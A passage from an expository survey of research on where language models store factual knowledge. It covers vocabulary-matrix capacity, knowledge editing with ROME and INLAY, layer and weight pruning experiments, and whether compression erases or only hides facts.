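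These large numbers depend on every input having a different answer, which is unrealistic for facts, since hundreds of landmarks are in Paris. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity may fall to about *d* when inputs share answers. For example, if a matrix has to sort landmarks into Paris and Rome, only the difference between the two cities' rows matters, and that difference has *d* numbers. If the hidden states were random, the classical limit for sorting them into two arbitrary groups would be about 2*d*, or roughly 8,000 landmarks in LLaMA-7B.

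The vocabulary matrix could handle many more facts if the hidden states for all Parisian landmarks shared a component, since the row for "Paris" could align with it. But the blocks would then have done most of the recall already, by putting a marker for Paris into the hidden state. Covering more facts with the vocabulary matrix therefore requires the blocks to do more of the recall.

In a real model, each fact can be worded in many ways, which give different hidden states, and the same matrix also has to predict all other text. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide hidden states, the embeddings and the vocabulary matrix were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. A trained matrix may therefore distinguish far fewer hidden states than its size allows.

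Ordinary training could still store some subject–answer links in the matrix. Nichani and colleagues point out that one step of gradient descent on a simple objective produces the sum-of-products memory. The updates that Press and Wolf described work in much the same way. If the hidden state contains a trace of the Eiffel Tower whenever "Paris" comes next, the updates will add some of that trace to the row for "Paris". But once the blocks make "Paris" very likely, the updates become tiny.

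So the vocabulary matrix has room for thousands of facts, but a model doesn't have to store them there. Nichani and colleagues also constructed a one-block transformer that answers every question in an artificial set of facts. Its output vectors are random, and either the attention module or the feed-forward network can store the facts if it is large enough. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a trained model stores facts in its vocabulary matrix.

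### Retraining the matrix after removing blocks

One way to investigate this is to remove some blocks and retrain only the vocabulary matrix. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, which compared ways to repair shortened models. They removed eight of the 32 blocks of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and retrained different parts of the remaining model on Alpaca-cleaned, a set of instructions and answers with about 12.7 million tokens.

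They chose the eight blocks in two ways. The first method removed the last eight. The second used an estimate of how much the model's error would rise without each block, and removed blocks 22 to 29, leaving the last few in place. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, where the intact model scored 67.9% and guessing would give 25%.

| Retrained weights | Last eight blocks removed | Blocks 22–29 removed |
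|---|---|---|
| LoRA matrices in the remaining blocks | 63.4% | 28.6% |
| Vocabulary matrix only | 61.2% | 43.2% |
| Vocabulary matrix and last remaining block | 66.3% | 56.8% |
| Vocabulary matrix and last two | 65.9% | 60.6% |
| Vocabulary matrix and last three | 65.7% | 62.8% |

Lu and colleagues compare ways of retraining the shortened model but give no score for it without retraining. Their results therefore show its accuracy after retraining, but not how much accuracy the retraining restored.

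After the last eight blocks were removed, the retrained matrix received the hidden state from block 24, much like the heads that Wallat and colleagues trained for BERT's earlier blocks. With this matrix, the pruned model scored within seven points of the intact one on MMLU. The matrix is very unlikely to have learned the exam's facts from the instructions it was trained on. The model answers MMLU with the letters A to D, and "B" stands for a different answer in each question, so the row for "B" can't store the link between a subject and its answer. The first 24 blocks must therefore have worked out most of the right choices, and the matrix had to learn only how to read them from the hidden state.

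Results from different training texts support this interpretation. When the researchers retrained the matrix and the last three remaining blocks on Dolly-15k, another instruction dataset, the shortened model scored 67.5% on MMLU, almost as much as the intact one. When they used MMLU's own training questions, it scored only 58.9%. If the model had needed to relearn exam facts, we would expect the exam questions to help most.

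The model in the second column did worse even though it kept the original last blocks. One likely reason is that those blocks had learned to process the output of block 29 and now received the output of block 21. Retraining only the vocabulary matrix left this mismatch in place. Retraining the last three blocks as well raised accuracy from 43.2% to 62.8%. Since the training text was the same, most of this 20-point difference probably didn't come from lost facts.

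LoRA is a useful control because it left the vocabulary matrix unchanged and adjusted the remaining blocks instead. With the last eight blocks removed, LoRA scored slightly higher on MMLU than training a new vocabulary matrix and leaving the blocks unchanged. On the average of eight tests, it scored lower, at 52.7% compared with 56.0% for the new matrix. The blocks and the matrix have to match, and training can adjust either one. The comparison doesn't show which part matters more, because the vocabulary matrix has 525 million weights and the LoRA matrices have only 16 million.

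Namburi and colleagues reduced Vicuna-7B to near guessing by pruning its vocabulary matrix. Lu and colleagues also tested a later version of that model, removing its last eight blocks and retraining only the vocabulary matrix. It scored 70.6% on PIQA and 61.6% on Winogrande, compared with 77.2% and 69.5% when intact. Brief retraining might have repaired much of the damage in the 2023 pruning experiment too, although pruning damaged the matrix itself, while removing blocks gave it hidden states it had not been trained on.

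Lu and colleagues left Gemma2-2B out of this comparison because its weights are tied, so it has no separate vocabulary matrix to retrain.

### Writing one fact into one row

Retraining changes the whole matrix, whereas an edit aims to change a single fact. The smallest possible edit to the vocabulary matrix would add a multiple of one hidden state to one row. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, we could replace the row for "Rome" with

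w_Rome + c h_tower,

where *h_tower* is the last hidden state for the original prompt. For any other prompt with hidden state *h*, this raises the score of "Rome" by *c* times *h_tower* · *h*.

In this example with invented numbers, all hidden states have length 1, "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 points on every prompt below, and we set *c* to 5.

| Prompt | Similarity to the edited prompt | Increase for "Rome" | New answer |
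|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | 1 | 5 | Rome |
| The Louvre is in the city of | 0.9 | 4.5 | Rome |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to | 0.6 | 3 | Paris |

The edit also changes the model's predicted location for the Louvre, and it fails on the reworded prompt. This would happen if the last hidden state reflected the wording and the expected answer more than the subject. We could reduce the unwanted changes by adding only the part of *h_tower* that distinguishes it from other hidden states, as ROME does with its matrix *C*. This works only if *h_tower* still contains such a part. If the blocks have already retrieved "Paris" for both buildings, the two hidden states may differ very little in ways that identify the building.

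A successful edit to the matrix would therefore be informative, even though it wouldn't show where the old fact was stored. If the edit changed the model's answers to reworded prompts but not its answers about the Louvre, the last hidden state would have to identify the subject, and the vocabulary matrix could in principle have held the link between the subject and the old answer. If most facts couldn't be edited this way, the matrix would be a much less plausible place for them to be stored.

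### INLAY: changing a score from outside the model

A system can also change an answer at the output by adjusting a token's score directly, without changing the matrix. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) does this with a system called INLAY. Like SERAC, INLAY keeps edits in a memory outside the model. Each row of the memory contains a key, which represents the edited question, and the tokens of the new answer. A separate network, called a sentence encoder, computes each key by turning the question into a vector.

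When a question arrives, INLAY finds the stored key most similar to it. A gate then decides whether the edit applies. It checks that the similarity is high enough, that the best match is clearly ahead of the next one, and that the question concerns the same relation as well as the same subject. If the edit passes, INLAY adds a bias β to the score of the next token *t* in the stored answer:

z_t′ = z_t + β, if the gate accepts the edit;
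z_t′ = z_t, otherwise.

The bias is large enough to make *t* the top token. INLAY repeats this for each token of the answer, then stops intervening. Singh describes the change as a bias along the token's direction in the vocabulary matrix, but it raises only *t*'s score. Adding *t*'s row of that matrix to the hidden state would also raise the score of every token with a similar row, so raising "Rome" this way might also raise "Milan".

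The new fact is in the memory, not in the vocabulary matrix. As with SERAC, deleting the edit brings the old answer back. If we replace "Rome" with "Berlin" in that row, the same matrix will produce "Berlin". If the bias applied to every prompt, the model would merely say "Rome" more often. The bias represents a fact about the Eiffel Tower only because the key and the gate determine when it applies.

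The vocabulary matrix isn't needed for an edited answer. If we set all its weights to zero, the ordinary scores would all be zero and the biased token would still have the highest score. INLAY's success is therefore no evidence of what the matrix stores.

Li built a related memory into the model itself by writing facts about a user into a table near the end of the network. The model looks up a row of this table when a particular sequence of words occurs. In one version, a row pointed roughly in the direction of the answer's row in the vocabulary matrix, with a cosine similarity of 0.59 to 0.65. When Li trained the rows for better recall, the similarity fell to 0.16 to 0.24. The vectors that gave better recall were therefore not simply copies of the answer's row in that matrix, probably because they also have to keep the scores of competing tokens low.

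INLAY works well when a question asks for the edited fact itself. After 5,000 edits from CounterFact, GPT-J gave the new answer to 99.8% of the original prompts and 87.1% of the reworded ones, while 82.6% of its answers about similar subjects correctly stayed the same. These scores mainly measure how well the sentence encoder and the gate match questions to edits.

They also don't test much of what the gate is supposed to do. Singh ran every possible action on 1,689 questions from three sets of edited facts, and ignoring the memory was never the only action that gave the right answer. Every question concerned an edited fact, so a gate that always accepted would have done as well as a perfect one. When Singh deleted the relevant edit for half the questions, ignoring the memory became the only right action for 52 of them.

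INLAY does worse on RippleEdits, which tests whether an edit has the right consequences. If the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome, its country should become Italy, but its height should stay the same. Singh made 100 edits to GPT-J with each method:

| Method | Consequences of the edit correct | Other facts about the subject correct |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| New fact supplied in the prompt | 45.7% | 27.6% |
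| ROME | 16.6% | 6.3% |
| INLAY | 31.3% | 5.1% |

INLAY's low score for other facts comes largely from the gate, which often accepts an edit when the question is about the same subject but a different relation. A question about the tower's height might then get the answer "Rome". Singh later found that a bug had disabled the relation check in these runs, but fixing it raised GPT-J's overall score only from 22.5% to 22.8%.

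INLAY has a more basic problem with the consequences of an edit. It changes the score after the last block has finished, so no part of the network can use "Rome" to work out "Italy". A fact in the prompt passes through every block and can affect everything computed from it. ROME also makes its edit early enough for later blocks to use, but it scored below INLAY here, so editing early isn't enough to produce the right consequences.

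## Pruning other parts of the network and comparing what is lost

In the 2023 study, pruning the vocabulary matrix lowered scores on three quite different tests together, which made it hard to tell whether the model had lost facts or its ability to output them. Other researchers have removed whole blocks, parts of feed-forward networks, attention heads and small sets of individual weights, and some also checked which abilities survived.

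### Removing whole late blocks

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reasoned that if a model still answers questions after losing a block, it did not need that block's weights to store the knowledge. To find blocks that contribute little, they ran each model on ordinary text and compared the hidden state entering block ℓ with the one *n* blocks later, at the last token:

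d = (1/π) arccos( h_ℓ · h_(ℓ+n) / (|h_ℓ| |h_(ℓ+n)|) ).

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. For each *n*, the researchers removed the *n* consecutive blocks with the smallest distance and connected the layers on either side. They then trained the model with LoRA on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text to repair the damage.

Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, stayed nearly flat as they removed more blocks, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at a different point in each family of models:

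| Model | Share of blocks removed when MMLU collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

Llama-2-70B could lose more than 30 of its 80 blocks. The removable blocks were mostly in the deeper part of the network, but the last block changed the hidden state so much that Gromov and colleagues advise never removing it. This "final layer" is a transformer block, not the vocabulary matrix, which they left in place throughout.

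Lu and colleagues' Llama model scored well on MMLU without its last block after they retrained the vocabulary matrix, so that block may mainly put the hidden state into the form the matrix expects.

Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler method, removing the blocks just below the last one. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but after retraining the results nearly matched those from choosing the blocks more carefully. They take this as strong evidence that retraining repaired the connection between the remaining blocks and did not teach the model new knowledge.

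So Llama-2-70B could choose the right answers on MMLU without many of its late blocks. This counts against the idea that knowledge is mainly in the last blocks. It does not show that those blocks store no facts, because earlier blocks might hold the same facts too.

By contrast, scores on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) fell with any amount of pruning. The drop on GSM8K does not seem to come from errors building up over many tokens of working, because MMLU accuracy again stayed flat at first when the researchers had the model write out its reasoning. They therefore suggest that the late blocks matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge.

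### What multiple-choice tests can miss

A model can pass MMLU by ranking the right letter above three others. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this affects pruning results. They removed one block at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the options, only the earliest blocks seemed important. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle or late blocks also lowered the score substantially.

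The questions were the same, so the difference comes from the scoring method. Song and colleagues attribute it to multi-step reasoning and coherence over long text. A simpler possibility is that the damaged models still ranked the right option highest but failed to produce it in a form the scoring program recognised.

Removing a few blocks can also harm some generation tasks more than others. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model with two blocks removed kept 91% of its original score on news summarisation and 88% on GSM8K, but only 69% and 71% on two programming tests.

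Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, compared multiple-choice and written answers to the same questions. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with WANDA, which ranks weights by their own size and the size of the activations they multiply. They then took questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats. For 12% of these in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer.

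In these cases, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 among about 152,000 tokens. For example, the pruned model wrote "the 15th century" instead of "Around 1427" when asked when the Azores were discovered. The first token of "Around 1427" now ranked third.

Every prompt included a passage containing the answer, so these failures are weak evidence about recall from memory. But they show that a model can rank an answer first among four options without ranking it first in its whole vocabulary. The flat MMLU curves in Gromov and colleagues' experiment may therefore overstate how many facts the shortened models could still state without being given options.

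### Removing parts of late feed-forward networks can help

Pruning late layers sometimes makes recall better. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, simplified one weight matrix at a time using singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of rank-1 terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on are ordered from largest to smallest. LASER (Layer-Selective Rank Reduction) keeps the first *k* terms and deletes the rest, without retraining.

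On CounterFact, which includes questions such as "What was Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue?", the best single reduction raised GPT-J's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. Accuracy rose by only two points for RoBERTa (17.3% to 19.3%) and Llama-2 7B (35.6% to 37.6%). The researchers chose the matrix and the number of terms using a fifth of the questions and measured accuracy on the rest, so the gains don't come from fitting the test questions.

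In GPT-J, reducing early feed-forward matrices did harm, while reducing those from about layer 20 of 28 onward helped. Attention matrices could also lose many terms, but with little benefit. General prediction worsened only slightly, with perplexity on GPT-J's training data rising from 4.8 to at most 5.0.

Most of the facts that GPT-J recovered were rare in its training data. The researchers searched that data for texts that mention both the subject and the answer, and accuracy rose most for facts with few such texts. Before the reduction, GPT-J often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When the researchers kept only the terms that the reduction had deleted, the model gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as a different language.

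Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two groups of terms favour different answers, and that adding them together lets a generic word win. Invented scores show how this could happen:

| Token | From the kept terms | From the deleted terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| English | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| the | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The kept terms alone give "French", the deleted terms alone give "English", and the whole matrix gives "the".

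*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) proposes a different explanation, that late feed-forward networks may learn which words commonly follow others, such as "the" after "in". Deleting some of their terms would then make the generic word less likely, so the model could give the factual answer instead.

Under either explanation, GPT-J already had the information for the right answer, and part of a late layer was hiding it. That information could have been in earlier blocks or in the terms LASER kept from the same matrix. Keeping 1% of the terms in one of GPT-J's feed-forward matrices would leave about 40 terms, with 820,000 numbers in total. At one bit per number and 16 bits per fact, those terms could store about 50,000 facts. Sharma and colleagues make no claim about where the facts are.

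### When recall fails and other abilities survive

If a pruned model can't say who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed* but can still find the name in a passage and write it down, it has probably lost the fact rather than the ability to read the question or produce the answer. We can't tell which it has lost if pruning makes it do badly at every task.

Jin and colleagues made this comparison on OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights. They used SparseGPT, which removes weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. The table shows how far they could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of the intact models' accuracy.

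| Task | What the prompt provides | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | no evidence | 30% |
| WebQuestions | no evidence | 40% |
| TriviaQA, filtered | passage with the answer | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions | passage with the answer | 60% |
| DissentQA | passage with a made-up answer | 70% |

They did not prune the vocabulary matrix, so the same intact matrix produced the answers in every row. Damage to it can't explain why recall failed first.

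Recall may still have failed first only because remembered answers usually have a smaller lead over the alternatives than copied ones do. Forgetting a fact could even improve results on the test with made-up answers, because the true answer would compete less with the false one.

Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared separately trained models of different sizes. Smaller models recalled fewer facts while still using the prompt well, even though no weights had been removed from them. This fits the idea that each stored fact takes up some of a network's capacity, but it also means the pattern doesn't depend on removing the particular weights that held the facts.

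Song and colleagues also found that removing a single block from LLaMA-3.1-8B did less harm on science questions when the prompt included supporting evidence than when the model had to answer from memory. The difference was largest for middle and late blocks, which suggests that these blocks contribute to recall in a way that evidence in the prompt can partly replace.

*Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (Martra, 2025) reports an even sharper contrast for feed-forward networks. Martra pruned every block of two Llama-3.2 models, removing the feed-forward neurons whose incoming weights covered the narrowest range and leaving attention unchanged. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and MUSR tests multi-step reasoning.

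| Test | 1B model, intact | 40% of neurons removed | 3B model, intact | 10% of neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.1% | 26.9% | 56.1% | 43.3% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 2.1% | 26.8% | 14.2% |
| IFEval | 10.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| MUSR | 34.0% | 42.9% | 36.4% | 37.3% |

Martra proposes that neurons with small weights mainly store and retrieve facts, while those with large weights handle instructions and procedures. The 3B model's results support this better than the 1B model's, because the smaller model was only six points above guessing on MMLU before pruning.

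The division between knowledge and other abilities is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Martra counts GSM8K as a test of knowledge, but it mostly requires arithmetic, and Gromov and colleagues use it to test reasoning. Both models also had very low IFEval scores before pruning because they had no instruction training. Pruning changes how a model writes, so a pruned model might follow a few more checkable instructions, such as a word limit, by accident.

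Martra treats another apparent improvement as a scoring effect. As MMLU scores fell, scores rose on a version of TruthfulQA that measures how a model spreads probability over true and false answers. On the version that requires the single correct answer, the 1B model's score rose only from 23.4% to 23.8%. A damaged model that spreads its probability more evenly can score higher on the first version without knowing more.

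The results depended heavily on which neurons were removed. Martra tried three other rankings, and in the 1B model each caused a general collapse after removing only 10% of the neurons. The contrast is therefore evidence only about the neurons that this one ranking selects. It also can't show how deep in the network the lost knowledge was, because Martra pruned every block by the same proportion.

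### Small sets of weights that delete chosen facts

A more direct test is to look for weights whose removal deletes some facts and spares others. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-2 models in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*. They trained a mask, which is a set of on/off switches, one for each weight. The training rewarded masks that switched off few weights, made the model uncertain about a chosen set of facts, and left its predictions for other facts and ordinary text unchanged.

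The facts were mostly of the type "a cafe is a restaurant". For seven sets from the WordNet database, each with 11 to 19 facts, the average changes in GPT-2 small's perplexity were:

| What they removed | Chosen facts (162.4 when intact) | Other facts (73.2) | Ordinary text (37.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights found by the mask | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights, same number | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
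| Neurons found by a similar mask | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |

Removing the chosen weights caused highly specific damage, which carried over to 20 other wordings. Removing whole neurons also harmed unrelated facts, probably because each neuron contributes to many predictions.

The mask selected 1.4% of the eligible weights, which included only the upper half of the blocks and not the vocabulary matrix. In GPT-2 small, that half has about 42 million weights, so the mask selected about 600,000, or more than 30,000 for each fact. Storing one fact should take only a few bytes, so most of these weights are unlikely to be a record of the facts. Removing them may instead break the process that retrieves the facts.

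The selected weights were densest in the first and last blocks of the searched half. Attention modules contained more of them than feed-forward networks did, often in particular heads. Bayazit and colleagues excluded the lower half, reasoning that early layers handle more basic features of language, so these results don't show that the facts are in the upper half.

Repeated searches for the same facts from different random starts found mostly different weights. Two such sets typically shared only 3% to 4% of their combined weights. Two random sets of this size would share about 0.7%, so the overlap is more than chance but still small. Removing only the weights common to three searches raised perplexity on the chosen facts by just 7.9.

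Removing any one of the sets was enough to suppress the facts. If the sets were spare copies of the facts, the remaining ones would still have supplied the answer. The results look more like what we would expect from a process with many steps, which can fail at any of them.

The comparison with other facts also has a weakness, because the researchers excluded every fact that shared a word with the chosen ones. A mask that only made "restaurant" a less likely output would suppress "a cafe is a restaurant" without harming any of the facts in the comparison. The test on ordinary text partly guards against this, but suppressing a rare word would hardly affect an average over a whole corpus. Asking the model to copy "restaurant" from the prompt would be a better check.

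Bayazit and colleagues also tested whether the deletion survived further training. They removed the weights linked to 363 common-sense questions, then fine-tuned the model on other questions from the same benchmark. When they trained only a new output layer, the model scored 14.4 points lower on the 363 questions than the intact model with the same training. Removing random weights instead led to a gap of 3.2 points. When they trained the whole model, the gap from removing the linked weights was only 3.6 points. Training the whole model had either made the facts accessible again or helped the model answer in some other way.

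### Attention heads and memorised text

Models also memorise passages word for word. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, count a passage as memorised if the model, given its first *k* tokens, reproduces the next *k* exactly. They trained on/off switches for attention heads, aiming to remove as many heads as possible without worsening predictions on Wikipedia text.

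In GPT-2 XL, this removed 729 of the 1,200 heads. With *k* at 32, the number of memorised passages fell 91.5%, from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 random heads reduced memorisation even further, to 330 passages, but raised perplexity to 147. That model had lost the ability to predict text in general, so its failure to repeat passages means little.

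The researchers then used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, to choose a different set of 558 heads. Removing these heads reduced the count to 1,133. They conclude that memorisation is spread over many heads.

The 91.5% drop may overstate how much was erased, because one wrong token in 32 counts as failure. If the pruned model still predicted 92.6% of the tokens correctly, with errors independent of each other, it would reproduce only about 8.5% of the passages, so many could remain largely in the weights. On memorised text, the top token's lead over the next one fell from 7.7 points to 3.9, still more than twice the lead on other text.

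Verbatim memorisation also differs from factual recall. A model can repeat a passage about the Eiffel Tower without being able to answer a question about it, and the reverse is much more common. The experiment is evidence that attention helps models reproduce learned text, but it didn't test whether the pruned models could still answer factual questions.

### Forgotten or out of reach

Hoang and colleagues asked whether compression erases facts or only disrupts the model's access to them. They compressed OPT-6.7B and Llama-7B, either by storing each weight in 3 bits or by pruning half of the weights, then compared two repairs. LoRA changes the weights and so could restore lost knowledge, while a learned prompt adds a short series of trained vectors before the question and leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers reasoned that if the prompt worked as well as LoRA, the knowledge must have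 survived compression.

Hoang and colleagues' best method trains two prompts and selects one for each question. On five tests of world knowledge, it raised the 3-bit Llama-7B's score from 50.6% to 52.2%, while the best LoRA version reached 50.8%. They conclude that compression had mostly displaced the knowledge rather than erased it.

The result supports this for the recovered answers, which were few. Across all nine tests, the best repairs added about one percentage point to the quantized models and 0.37 points to the pruned ones. LoRA's failure to add more doesn't show that the unrecovered facts were still in the models, since its training text may not have contained those facts.

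Wen and colleagues recovered much more, but their models were given a passage containing the answer. Pruning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always wrote its most probable token. When they sampled ten answers to each question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Including one solved example in the prompt reduced the drop from pruning in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

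Pruning in that experiment therefore mostly damaged the ranking of answers near the top. Smaller Qwen models, however, lost at least as much when they only had to pick an option, which looks more like a loss of information. The same checks on questions without a passage would show whether pruned facts also remain just below the top rank.

In *Knowledge Offloading*, Galliamov, Choenni and Titov (2026) tried to move knowledge out of a model. They pruned 12% of the weights and trained an extra module for each of six Wikipedia topics, such as history or science. Each module consists of LoRA matrices and a set of trained vectors that the model can attend to as if they were earlier tokens. The researchers trained the pruning and the modules together, so the pruning could remove whatever the modules could replace.

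The table gives MMLU accuracy. In a second version of the experiment, each module covered a language instead of a topic and was trained on texts from Wikisource, an online library.

| Model | Intact | Pruned, topic version | With topic modules | Pruned, language version | With language modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.0% | 24.9% | 52.0% | 31.6% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.4% | 32.9% | 61.0% | 32.6% | 41.3% |
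| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 40.8% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 41.5% |

The topic modules recovered most of what the model lost from pruning alone. But they had plenty of opportunity to relearn facts, because each had 180 to 277 million weights and together they were trained on about 150 million tokens of Wikipedia to match the intact model's predictions.

The language modules recovered much less than the topic modules, especially in the 8B model, even though they were the same size and were trained to imitate the same intact model. If the modules only had to restore access to facts still in the pruned network, the training text should have mattered less. The difference suggests that the topic modules supplied some of the knowledge themselves, but the two versions also differed in which weights were pruned.
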